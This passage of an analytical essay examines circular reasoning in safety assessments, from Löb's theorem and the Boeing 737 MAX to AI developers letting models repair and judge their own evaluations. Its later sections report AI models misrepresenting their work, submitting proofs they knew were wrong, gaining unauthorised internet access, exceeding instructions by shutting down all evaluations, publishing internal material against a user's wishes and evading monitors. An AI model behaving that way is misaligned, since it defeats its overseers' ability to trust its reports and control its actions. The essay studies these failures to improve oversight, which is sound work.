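Circular reasoning enters when the assessor chooses which row to use. Suppose someone objects that the system could have tampered with the test, and the company replies that the system wouldn't, because it is safe. The company is then assuming the system is safe to justify using the 10% from the top row, although that figure describes what happens if the system is unsafe. If the bottom row is correct, the remaining probability of danger is about 10.5%, while the company believes it is about 1.2%.

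Repeating the test may not help. Suppose the 50% in the middle row means that half of all unsafe systems can force a pass every time and the other half never can, and that honest results vary independently between runs. After ten straight passes, about 539 of the 900 safe systems remain, along with the 50 unsafe ones that can always force a pass. The probability of safety is then about 0.915, which is lower than after a single pass. Once most of the other unsafe systems have failed, each further run removes about 5% of the remaining safe systems and none of those that can force a pass, so each additional pass lowers the probability of safety. Ten passes on the sound test would leave almost no doubt that a system is safe.

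A company can also count one result twice. Suppose it raises its estimate to 0.988 because of the release evaluation, cites that estimate in the internal-use review, and then uses the review as the starting point when it weighs the same evaluation again. The formula gives about 0.999, although nobody has collected new evidence. Each further repetition would bring the figure closer to certainty.

In the middle row of the example, where the test is only partly independent, a pass still lowers the probability of danger from 10% to about 6%. So a test with a circular element can still be evidence if an unsafe system would be clearly more likely to fail it than a safe one. The difficulty is estimating how often an unsafe system could force a pass, and the assessor can't get that estimate from the system's own good results.

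### Löb's theorem

Mathematical proof does not fully avoid this problem, because a formal system is limited in what it can prove about its own proofs. Let F be a consistent set of axioms and rules that is strong enough for basic arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check. F can represent its own proofs as numbers, so it can express the sentence "F proves P" for any statement P. If F is trustworthy, every sentence of the form "if F proves P, then P" should be true. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that F can prove such a sentence only when it can prove P.

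The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose F proves "if F proves P, then P".
2. A standard technique for building self-referring sentences gives a sentence L that, according to F, is equivalent to "if F proves L, then P".
3. F can work out what would follow if it proved L. It would also prove "if F proves L, then P", because L is equivalent to that. And it would prove "F proves L", because it can verify any proof it has. From these two it would prove P. So F establishes "if F proves L, then F proves P".
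4. Together with step 1, this gives "if F proves L, then P".
5. That sentence is equivalent to L, so F has now proved L.
6. F can verify this proof, which gives "F proves L". By step 4, P follows.

If F could prove that all its proofs are correct, it could prove "if F proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, F would then prove "0 = 1" and be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore can't prove that everything it proves is true, even when that is the case. For any single statement P, F can prove "if F proves P, then P is true" only if it can already prove P, so the guarantee adds nothing.

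A stronger system can prove that F's proofs are correct. We can build one by adding that claim to F as an axiom. But the new system can't prove the same about its own proofs, so that would require an even stronger system, which brings back the regress.

The theorem only rules out F giving a blanket guarantee of all its own results. F can still verify that a particular proof follows the rules, and two different programs can check the same proof. A system's inability to prove its own soundness is not a sign of unreliability, since sound systems share it.

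The theorem is an even weaker analogy for companies and regulators. It requires exact rules of proof and a system that can represent those rules and reason about them. A certification body has no fixed set of axioms and no rule that forces it to accept every logical consequence of its statements, so it can declare that all its certificates are correct without having to certify everything. Unlike F, it can also collect evidence, weigh probabilities and revise its conclusions. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that institutions can't assess themselves. The objection to a company's blanket statement that its own approvals are sound comes from the earlier argument about evidence, because the company would probably make the same statement if they weren't.

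### Two components that rely on each other

Software verification shows that circular support is not always bad. Engineers often check a large program one component at a time. Because a component may fail if the rest of the program misbehaves, they specify both what it guarantees and what it assumes about the other components. This is called assume-guarantee reasoning.

Abadi and Plotkin (1992), in *A Logical View of Composition*, consider two components that each guarantee what the other assumes. They call the inference that both guarantees hold when the components run together "obviously (and intriguingly) circular" and explain that it isn't valid in general. It is valid, though, under certain conditions. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) cites 1981 work by Misra and Chandy among the proofs that justify rules for such reasoning by induction over time, starting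 at the first moment and working forward.

*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) gives a small example. Component C controls a number c, and component D controls a number d. Both numbers start at 0. Each component repeatedly copies the other's number into its own. Each guarantees that its own number will always be 0, assuming that the other's always is.

Both guarantees hold. If either number ever changed, there would have to be a first change. If that change was to c, then C must have copied a value other than 0 from d, but d was still 0 until then. The same argument applies to d, so neither number can ever change.

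The proof works because each component relies only on what the other has done so far. The value of c after ten steps depends on an earlier value of d, which depends on a still earlier value of c, and so on back to the start, where the programmers set both numbers to 0. The proof depends on that starting value, because if both numbers had started at 1, the same components would have copied 1 forever.

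Timing matters just as much. Suppose instead that c is 0 now if d is 0 now, and vice versa. These rules fit both numbers being 0, but they fit both being 1 equally well. The original I, T and E example has the same kind of circle, since its rules allowed both everything and nothing.

Suppose the two components stay the same but their guarantees change. C now guarantees that c will eventually be 1, assuming that d eventually will be, and D guarantees that d will eventually be 1, assuming that c eventually will be. Each component satisfies its specification, because it would copy the other's number if that number ever became 1 and stayed there. But both numbers start at 0 and never change, so the conclusion that both will eventually be 1 is false.

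Abadi and Lamport trace the difference to when each promise could be broken. "Always 0" can fail only at a particular moment, so there must be a first failure, and the argument can rule it out. Computer scientists call this kind of promise a safety property, a technical term unrelated to whether an AI system is dangerous. "Eventually 1" never fails at a particular moment, because the 1 could still come later, so there is no first failure to rule out. Organisations can get stuck in the same way. A developer may promise to repair a test once the auditor has approved the repair plan, while the auditor promises to approve the plan once the developer has repaired the test. Both can keep their promises forever while the plan stays unapproved and the test unrepaired.

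The wording of the promise also matters. On its obvious reading, "C guarantees its result if D meets the assumption" lets C break its guarantee first and be excused when D breaks the assumption later. Abadi and Lamport prevent this by requiring the guarantee to hold for at least one step longer than the assumption. Abadi and Plotkin add that the two guarantees must concern separate processes. If both were the same statement, each component would promise only that the statement holds if it holds, which is true of any statement.

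### Which circles unwind

Circular support is harmless when it can be restated as a series of steps that starts from an anchor. The order of the steps usually comes from time, so *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants*, which applies the method to computer networks, treats time as an explicit variable. Engineers could instead try to rank the components and check them in that order, but sometimes no fixed ranking exists. They can still order the components' states by time.

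Suppose two laboratories, A and B, check each other's weighing scales. In January, A checks its scale against an official standard weight. In February, B checks its scale against A's, and in March A checks its own against B's. A diagram with one point for each laboratory shows a circle, but a diagram with a separate point for each month shows a chain from A's March result back to B's February result, then to A's January result, and finally to the standard weight. If nobody had used a standard weight in January, the dates would still be in order, but the chain would begin with an assumption. Unlike a step in a valid proof, each comparison between real scales also loses a little accuracy, so the laboratories should go back to the standard weight from time to time.

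The same procedure shows the fault in the company's approval chain. Suppose the company does internal-use review I in March, accepts test software T in April and runs release evaluation E in June. The arrows from E to T and from T to I point to earlier steps. If the company defends the March review only by citing the June result, the arrow from I to E points forward in time and completes the circle, so adding dates doesn't remove it.

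The company could carry out a new internal-use review in July and cite E in it. This would put the dates in order, but E would still rely on T, and T on the March review. The July review could build on the March review if the March review had sound evidence of its own, but otherwise it would have the same gap in its evidence.

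## When the system under test helps to build the test

The company in the running example used a model to help write software that later tested the same model. Anthropic described a real case of this in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It explained why it thought the danger was small, but part of that explanation is circular.

### What Opus 4.6 did

Evaluation infrastructure is the software that sets a test's tasks, runs any code the model writes in reply, records the session and calculates the score. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively, through its coding tool Claude Code, to debug the infrastructure for the model's own evaluations, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model, meaning one with aims its developers didn't intend, could influence the software used to measure it.

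A repair to a test affects every later run, while an analysis affects only what people conclude from the scores. Either can go wrong without bad intent. Suppose a scoring program crashes on long answers, and a repair makes it skip them. The score then covers only the short answers. An engineer who wrote the repair would know this, but one who accepted it in a hurry might not. Anthropic warns that as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

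As another precaution, the company tested several snapshots of Opus 4.6 and included all their scores in its assessment of dangerous capabilities, often reporting the highest. This helps a little by limiting the harm from a single misleadingly low score, but a fault in software that every snapshot shares could lower all the scores together.

### Two reasons for calling the risk small

Anthropic concluded that the arrangement had posed no significant risk with Opus 4.6. It gave its reasons in one sentence. With the unstated steps added, the argument runs as follows:

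1. Prior belief: models that Anthropic trains by its current standard practices are unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals.
2. Test result: Anthropic found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. Opus 4.6 therefore probably has no such goals.
4. A model without such goals wouldn't distort its own evaluation in a dangerous way.
5. The model's work on the infrastructure therefore posed no significant risk.

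A coherent goal is one that a model pursues consistently across many tasks, as opposed to bad behaviour that appears only in particular situations.

The test result depends on the infrastructure, because certain faults in it could have kept Anthropic from finding a problem even if one existed. So the company trusts the infrastructure because it believes the model has no dangerous goals, believes this partly because of the test result, and trusts the test result because it trusts the infrastructure.

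Some of the evidence behind the test result lies outside this circle. Anthropic also drew on reports from staff and outside customers who had tried the model, and on tests by the UK AI Security Institute and two research groups, Apollo Research and Andon Labs. A fault in Anthropic's software wouldn't affect an outside tester's findings if the tester used its own software. However, Apollo learned little because the model so often recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic doesn't specify which evaluations Opus 4.6 worked on, so a reader can't tell how much of the test result depends on them.

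The prior belief need not rely on the infrastructure. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), released in April with Claude Mythos Preview, supports it with two arguments that don't depend on Opus 4.6's test scores. First, it argues that Anthropic's earlier models were too poor at concealment to hide a coherent goal reliably through heavy use, so warning signs should have appeared after release if one of them had been pursuing such a goal. The company saw none. Second, Anthropic's researchers tried to produce misaligned models on purpose and found that small changes to the normal training process didn't readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment.

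The belief has limits, some of which Anthropic acknowledges. A model might judge that getting caught was too risky and behave well for many months, in which case a clean history would prove little. The company thinks this is very unlikely for models up to the level of Opus 4.6, because it would expect such a model to have visibly failed earlier. It gave the argument less weight for Mythos Preview, which was a bigger step up in capability than previous releases, and noted that the experiments in deliberate misalignment had used the much weaker Claude Sonnet 4. More generally, no one can tell from a belief about how models usually turn out that a particular model is an exception.

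Within days of the release, a critic objected online that Anthropic's reasoning was circular, because the tool it used to look for the problem might be the cause of it. The critic added that Anthropic had offered no concrete remedy, only a promise to monitor the risk. The second complaint is fair, since the company said it was developing remedies but named none. The charge of circularity applies to the test result but not to Anthropic's prior belief. Anthropic could drop the test result and still have a non-circular argument, but that argument would be about its training process in general. The circularity weakens what it had learned about Opus 4.6 in particular.

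### Could the model have spoiled the assessment?

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 contains a better reply than the sentence in the system card. It separates the prior belief, the result of the alignment assessment, and the claim that the model was unable to undermine that assessment, partly because it was not reliable enough on complex tasks.

If that is true, a clean result is good evidence even though the model helped with the software. To hide a dangerous goal from a varied assessment, a model would have to avoid mistakes in interviews, simulated tasks, use by staff and transcripts that people read. A model that often fails at long tasks would probably make a mistake somewhere. Similarly, the woman's account of her afternoon in the market was some evidence because she had so many chances to contradict herself.

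The reply works only if the evidence of the model's limits doesn't depend on software the model repaired. If Anthropic's only evidence that Opus 4.6 was unreliable were scores from that software, the argument would again be circular. Weeks of staff watching the model fail at ordinary work would avoid this problem. Anthropic reports that METR, an outside organization, and an internal stress-testing team reviewed a similar argument in its pilot report on sabotage risk, with access to evidence beyond the published text. Both endorsed the company's estimate of the risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence for it.

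An argument from inability also weakens as models improve. Opus 4.6 was better than its predecessors at completing suspicious side tasks without alerting automated monitors, according to its system card, and the next model was better still.

A discovery six months later showed another weakness in the test result. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models were running without cyber safeguards so that testers could measure their abilities, and a set-up mistake in an outside company's test environment had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic had found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, so many that it relied on AI agents for the search. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved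 internet access, which Anthropic noticed in August while assembling material to share with METR. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

That was the month before the system card came out. Unauthorised access during a hacking test does not prove a coherent hidden goal, so Anthropic's statement may still be correct. But the company made it without knowing about a serious incident in its own records. The weight of a statement like "We found no evidence" depends on how thorough the search was. An honest oversight is enough to explain this omission, which came to light during preparation for an outside review.

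### Why staff use comes first

Timing makes the problem hard to avoid. Developers can't finish the release evaluation until they have a final model, and by then staff may have used earlier snapshots for weeks. The newest snapshot is often the best coding tool in the company, so engineers who have to repair a test quickly have a strong reason to use it.

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let staff use a snapshot as soon as it looked ready on the capability and safety tests run during training. This check is the internal-use review I in the running example. The release evaluation E comes later and runs on test software T, which staff may have repaired with the snapshot's help. There is no circle as long as the early tests are enough to justify I. If they were too weak to justify it, and someone later asks why it was safe to let the model work on the test software, the company will be tempted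 to answer that the release evaluation went well.

Another fault in that answer is that the release evaluation tests a different version of the model. Suppose a March snapshot repairs the test software and the final model takes the test in May. Training in between might have removed a dangerous habit that the snapshot had. The final model could then be safe and pass for that reason, even though the snapshot had damaged the test. So even a sound pass in May is little evidence that the company was right to trust the March snapshot. The two versions are also not independent, since a habit acquired early in training can survive to the end.

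### The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview

Permitting internal use therefore requires its own evidence, gathered before the permission takes effect. Anthropic first formally attempted this in February 2026. Early results had suggested that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable, and the company worried about what a misaligned model could do inside its systems. For 24 hours, it kept the first usable version out of Claude Code and similar tools and gave access only to a small testing group.

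Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability, which is the study of a model's internal workings, ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. In its system card, Anthropic describes several of them:

- An automated audit of the model's behaviour in simulated situations, and a second version in which researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test.
- Checks for deliberately poor performance on tests of dangerous capabilities.
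- A replay of a week of real coding requests from staff, under monitoring.
- A review of the model's recent behaviour in training.
- Attempts by security specialists to get the model to steal its own weights, the numbers that make it up, or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

The team combined the results into one recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before lifting the block. This order prevented one form of circularity, because most engineers couldn't yet use the model as a coding agent and so couldn't use it to repair the tests used to decide whether to give them access.

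The reviewers found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The model refused to help steal weights or keys, even under pressure, and in one case it told the user about a malicious instruction instead of following it. But it was clearly better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor noticing. It could also do more reasoning without writing it down, which made it more plausible that strategic thinking would leave no readable trace. And it sometimes misrepresented its work, for example by reporting steps it hadn't carried out or submitting mathematical proofs that it knew were wrong.

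Staff got access to the model on 24 February. Over the following weeks Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving early versions. In one, a version of the model published internal technical material on a public website, against the user's wishes. In another, a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, and it shut down every similar evaluation that anyone in the company was running, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to do what users had asked, though by unacceptable means, and had no separate hidden aim.

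Step 4 of the argument about Opus 4.6 covers sabotage but not recklessness or error. In the second incident, a model that had no dangerous goal, as far as anyone could tell, still damaged the company's evaluations. People notice quickly when their evaluations stop running, but a small mistake in how a program counts correct answers could go unnoticed for much longer.

Anthropic admits that the review caught none of the most concerning behaviour and that it hadn't known how risky the early versions were when it first let staff use them. It calls the review a coarse check for the most acute dangers and gives several reasons why it failed. The automated auditor could not easily imitate very long working sessions, where the worst behaviour occurred. That behaviour was also rare, so testers would have needed many more transcripts to see it. Because the group of testers was kept small, it tried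 the model on fewer kinds of work than staff later did, and a 24-hour limit encouraged everyone to look for blatant failures. The company intends to repeat the exercise for future models, with rehearsals on earlier snapshots and more tests inside the tools that staff use.

The permission had its own evidence, but that evidence was inadequate. Removing a circular dependence doesn't guarantee a correct decision. The best information about how the model behaved when staff used it came from that use, which is a reason to monitor internal use closely from the first day and to treat the first permission as open to revision.

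### When the test shapes the model

Anthropic used these incidents to change how it trained later versions of Mythos Preview. This can make the model depend on the test as well, because a model trained on the situations in its tests may learn to do well only in those situations.

To prevent this, Anthropic keeps three kinds of material apart. Engineers use monitoring and broad alignment audits to find problems, but they don't train on either or repeatedly adjust the model until it does well on them. When they find a problem, they build a small separate evaluation that recreates it and test remedies on that. The training data for the remedy comes from a third source. For Mythos Preview, the company designed the new training exercises to differ from its evaluations and didn't copy the settings in which staff had seen the worst behaviour, so an improvement in those settings would suggest that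 the model had learned something general.

The separation was imperfect. In about 8% of the model's reinforcement-learning episodes, a technical error exposed its written reasoning to the programs that calculated its rewards. The same error had affected Opus 4.6. Monitors read this reasoning for signs of trouble, and it becomes weaker evidence of what the model is doing if training rewards reasoning that looks good. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the model. It also found errors in its monitoring, evaluation and security. It judged that these posed no significant risk at this level of capability, but that the same standard of care would be insufficient for more capable models.

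### OpenAI's reviews between stages

Anthropic introduced its review with one model, whereas OpenAI requires a review before any model moves to a new stage. OpenAI explained in November 2026 that each review covers both the model and its safeguards, and that the balance between them changes from stage to stage. During research, the company doesn't yet trust the model's alignment, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring.

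This is a sensible starting point for a chain of approvals, because permission to continue the research doesn't presuppose that the model is safe. The difficulty comes once staff start to use the model. They can then let it reach the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, describes. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment, along with live monitoring and system-wide controls, so more depends on the evidence of alignment from the research stage. If models helped to produce that evidence, the question about Opus 4.6 arises again.

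OpenAI tests its safeguards by having teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of their isolated environments. It regards this as a way to find out whether containment holds against the abilities it has to contain. A successful breakout proves there is a gap, whatever the model's motives. But a failed attempt is reassuring only if the model really tried, and OpenAI can't establish that by assuming the model is cooperative.

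The containment failed in September 2026, when a research model obtained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. According to IT之家, it now has a central control that can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control is part of the systems that run the models and doesn't depend on each project having its own way to stop. This matters when models write much of the code, because the emergency stop should work even if a project's code is bad.

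Monitoring begins with automatic classifiers, which examine a model's internal activity and pass possible problems to automated investigators. These review the model's actions and any available reasoning. Likely breaches of critical security boundaries go to staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, as reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Pausing by default does not help when the automated layers wrongly dismiss a problem, because no alarm reaches staff.

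A review is also worth little if it never ends in a refusal. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee that oversees OpenAI's decisions, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows the company's governance, treats this as limited evidence that the oversight works. The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra in September is also some evidence that it works.

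OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes stronger documentation at the start of the chain. It calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. According to The Indian Express, its guidelines say that both AI agents and people should check training data, and that companies should store transcripts where nobody can later alter them. A permanent record lets investigators return to the original evidence even if they come to distrust the model that first analysed it. However, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not staff use or public release, where the step from one approval to the next matters most.

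### Models as investigators and judges

A model can take part in its own assessment by repairing the test software, running the test or marking the answers. In Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, an investigator model puts the tested model into simulated situations, and a judge model scores what happened. The audit of Mythos Preview had 2,300 such sessions.

Anthropic had always used an earlier model as the investigator, to reduce the risk that a model would mark its own work generously. But Mythos Preview was far better than its predecessors at inventing realistic situations and drawing out worrying behaviour, so an audit that used only an older investigator would have missed problems. Anthropic therefore ran the audit twice, once with Opus 4.6 as investigator and judge and once with Mythos Preview in both roles.

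The two audits differed in detail but gave the same overall trends. There was no measure on which Mythos Preview came out significantly worse than an earlier model in one audit and significantly better in the other, and Anthropic saw no sign that the model favoured itself. This is good evidence against strong favouritism, but weaker evidence against shared errors, which are possible because both judges are Claude models. The worrying behaviour that Mythos Preview found in itself is more convincing than any good marks it awarded, since a bias in its own favour would have hidden it.

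For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic gave these jobs to other models. Opus 4.8 and a Mythos model acted as investigators in about 3,200 sessions, with Mythos 5 as judge. Tools built on Opus 4.8 summarised about 1.5 million training episodes. Various Claude models then read about 400 full transcripts, and a person examined the noteworthy claims directly. Opus 5 therefore did not grade itself in the audit, but this arrangement does not establish who wrote or repaired the audit software.

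Anthropic also asked Mythos 5 to review a near-final draft of the alignment section of the Opus 5 system card. It gave Mythos 5 access to many internal discussions and asked whether the draft misrepresented them or left out important concerns. Mythos 5 judged the draft honest but found two main omissions. The draft didn't discuss how Opus 5 behaved when directing other AI agents, whose claims it sometimes passed on without checking. It also understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them. Anthropic revised the text and published Mythos 5's summary of its review. Such a review can show that a report matches what staff believed at the time, but not that the tests behind those beliefs were sound.

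Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows that the original issue remains. Claude still writes most of the company's production code, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi lists problems in the company's report, including a case of unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources and no monitoring. That case weakens any defence of internal use that relies on the company monitoring its models.

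The same report describes a model-run investigation of a safeguard failure. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the filters for biological-weapons content in contractors' conversations, along with the logging. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the affected period, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Sonnet 5 was judging people's messages rather than its own behaviour, but the count still omits any high-risk transcripts it failed to recognise. As the transcripts missing from the search for hacking incidents show, someone also needs to check a sample of what an automated search leaves out.

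In the September card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, because the incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. This is some evidence that the company's prior belief about its training responds to bad news. METR tested both 5.1 and 5.2 from outside the company, which provides evidence that need not pass through Anthropic's own software.

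Google tests its Gemini models with automated evaluations and with specialist teams who manually try to get past the safeguards, according to Kumari in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. This description doesn't establish whether Gemini helps to assess itself, because an automated evaluation might use a fixed answer key, an older model or the tested model itself.

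| Developer and model or period | Part that models played in testing | Safeguards named |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 | Repaired its own test software and analysed results | Monitoring of the risk, with further measures in development |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Investigated and judged itself in one of two audits | A second audit by Opus 4.6, and experts who read transcripts |
| Anthropic, Opus 5 | Other Claude models ran and judged the audit, and one reviewed the draft report | Separate models in these roles, and people who examined noteworthy claims |
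| OpenAI, November 2026 | Its strongest models attacked the containment | Several layers of protection, and a safety review before each new stage |
| Kumari on Google's Gemini | Automated evaluations of an unspecified kind | Manual attacks by specialist teams |

The case for giving models these jobs is practical. People can't read a million transcripts, and a weaker model may miss what a stronger one would find. OpenAI expects that models will soon do most security work, including defending against other models, because safeguards could then grow along with the abilities they have to control.

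Developers can test such a system on cases where they already know the answer. Anthropic tested part of its training monitor on realistic examples of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a loophole instead of doing the task. The monitor reliably caught about 90% of them. It also caught every one of several sets of examples that earlier research had linked to wider misalignment. Kumari reports that OpenAI has tested its monitoring systems on recorded and simulated incidents. The labels on these examples don't depend on the monitor being right, so the results can count as an anchor. They are less informative about kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought to include.

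Outside reviewers face a similar problem. When METR examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, its staff saw a draft internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Even so, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relies substantially on unpublished evidence, including Anthropic's internal evaluation suites. A reviewer who reads the results of those evaluations can find mistakes in the reasoning, but to find a fault in the software that produced the results, the reviewer would have to inspect it or run a separate test.

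## When a first assessment decides whether a stricter one is needed

In many approval chains, a lighter assessment determines whether anyone runs the separate, stricter test that could reveal a fault. Strict assessments are slow and expensive, so companies and regulators often start with a quick one, called a screening assessment, and go further only if it points to a serious risk. Doctors work the same way when they order a biopsy only for patients whose scan looks abnormal.

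Screening becomes circular when people treat a lack of bad news as proof that the screening was right. Suppose a company's screening assessment finds that a model poses little risk, so nobody does the stricter assessment. A year later someone asks whether the finding was correct, and the company replies that no evidence of serious risk has appeared. That supports the finding only if such evidence would probably have appeared had the risk been serious. The stricter assessment was the most likely source of that evidence, and the company skipped it because of the finding it is now defending.

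In a reliance graph, an arrow runs from "the risk is low" to "nobody has found a problem", because the company cites the second claim as support for the first. Another arrow runs back, because finding no problems means little unless the strict assessment was unnecessary, and the company's only reason to think it was unnecessary is that the risk is low.

### How missed cases disappear from the record

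Suppose a regulator screens 1,000 systems, of which 100 are dangerous. The screening flags 60 of the dangerous systems and, by mistake, 45 of the 900 safe ones. Specialists then examine these 105 systems strictly and, assuming they make no errors, find the 60 dangerous ones. The 895 unflagged systems go on sale, and 40 of them are dangerous.

The regulator then checks its files to see how well the screening works. It knows of 60 dangerous systems, all flagged by the screening. The files contain no dangerous system that the screening missed, because unflagged systems never receive the strict assessment that could identify them as dangerous. The screening therefore appears to catch 100% of dangerous systems, although it actually catches 60%.

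| Dangerous systems flagged, out of 100 | Dangerous systems on sale | Dangerous systems on record | Apparent catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 90 | 100% |
| 60 | 40 | 60 | 100% |
| 30 | 70 | 30 | 100% |

The apparent rate stays the same however bad the screening is. The industry looks safest under the worst screening, because only 30 dangerous systems are recorded. Medical researchers call this verification bias. Accidents may eventually expose some of the missed systems, so the error matters most where harm is rare, slow to appear or hard to trace.

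A random sample would correct it. If the specialists also examined 100 of the 895 cleared systems, they would expect to find four or five dangerous ones, and the chance of finding none would be below 1%. The regulator could then estimate that about 40 had slipped through. This works because the systems are chosen at random, regardless of what anyone already believes about them.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

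In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed soon after take-off, killing all 346 people on board. Both times, a single faulty sensor set off the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down. The sensor measures the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. Every 737 MAX has two, but Boeing designed MCAS to use one at a time, contrary to long-standing engineering principles and a rule of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), according to the House Transportation Committee (2020).

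MCAS began as a modest system for steep turns at high speed. Boeing later adapted it for low speeds, where it acted much more aggressively, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The review's members came from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities.

During certification, engineers make a functional hazard assessment, in which they assess how serious each possible failure would be. For MCAS, Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, and counter it with the ordinary controls. It therefore rated unintended MCAS operation in normal flight as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, examines these assumptions.

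The rating determined whether two more rigorous analyses were required. Indonesia's accident investigators explained in their 2019 report on the first crash that these analyses were compulsory only for failures rated higher than "major". In a failure modes and effects analysis, engineers work out what happens if each component fails. In a fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work back to the failures that could cause it. Either would probably have drawn attention to an aggressive system that depended on one sensor.

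Boeing tested its assumption in a simulator, but the test pilots had to deal only with the stabiliser's movement. The NTSB found that the tests didn't reproduce the sensor failure that caused this movement and, in real flight, also shook the control column and set off speed and altitude warnings. The tests left out the conditions most likely to prove the assumption wrong. In remarks quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, later described a gap between the certification's assumptions and the experience of crews who faced several alarms at once.

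Boeing had some contrary evidence. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to unintended MCAS activation in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing didn't tell the FAA, a failure of disclosure that can happen without any circular reasoning.

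The FAA was also badly placed to question the rating. It lets a manufacturer's own employees approve parts of a design on the agency's behalf, and Boeing put "undue pressures" on some of those employees, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, as reported by Insurance Journal (2019). The FAA had too few specialists on the project. It knew too little about MCAS to properly assess which certification work Boeing should do, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). The review panel thought that FAA staff who fully understood MCAS would probably have demanded further analysis of its unusual use of the stabiliser. Because MCAS seemed harmless, the agency had little reason to carry out the close examination that might have cast doubt on that assessment.

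Even after the first crash, the FAA's immediate remedy relied on the pilots. In November 2018 the agency ordered a change to the flight manual that gave crews a procedure to follow. The aircraft kept flying until the second crash four months later.

The House committee blamed faulty assumptions, Boeing's secrecy and weak oversight, so circularity is only part of the explanation. The NTSB came closest to describing it when it criticized FAA guidance for letting manufacturers assume how pilots would respond without clear direction on the effect of multiple alerts. It called for more robust ways of validating such assumptions, which would provide independent evidence for the severity rating before anyone used it to decide which analyses to skip.

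### Claude Opus 4.6 and the survey of 16 staff

AI developers also use screening assessments. Under the policy Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4.6, a model crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have to write a case identifying the most immediate risks from misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them. The policy didn't require this below the threshold, so whether Anthropic had to give a fuller account of the model's goals depended on a judgement about the model's abilities.

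Anthropic had tried to make this judgement with automated research tasks. If a model fails tasks that an entry-level researcher can do, it can't replace that researcher. A pass is less informative, because the model may still lack other skills that the job needs. Anthropic could easily rule out the threshold for models that scored below certain marks, and Opus 4.6 had roughly reached those marks. On one task, it used experimental tools to make a piece of code run 427 times faster. The mark was 300 times, which Anthropic considered equivalent to 40 hours of expert work. On a set of small research projects, it scored about 0.61 against a mark of 0.6.

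Because most of the tests could no longer rule anything out, Anthropic relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether the model could probably replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to the surrounding tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model already could.

Anthropic then contacted the five people who had answered positively, some of whom had said other things that seemed inconsistent with their answers. It reported that all five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. The system card lists the result as none out of 16. Anthropic conceded that the decision was more tenuous than for any previous model and placed Opus 4.6 in a "gray zone".

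Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, used the decision to limit a further examination. One section considers the danger that AI could automate research and so greatly speed up progress in fields such as weapons or AI itself. Because Anthropic believed that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate such research, the section concentrated on the model's capabilities and didn't separately discuss how people used it or how it behaved. Anthropic promised a more comprehensive report if it became less confident, but evidence about use might itself have reduced that confidence. The company also tracked how quickly its models were improving, which could have revealed a problem without that evidence, though it had low confidence in the measurement.

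### METR's two reviews

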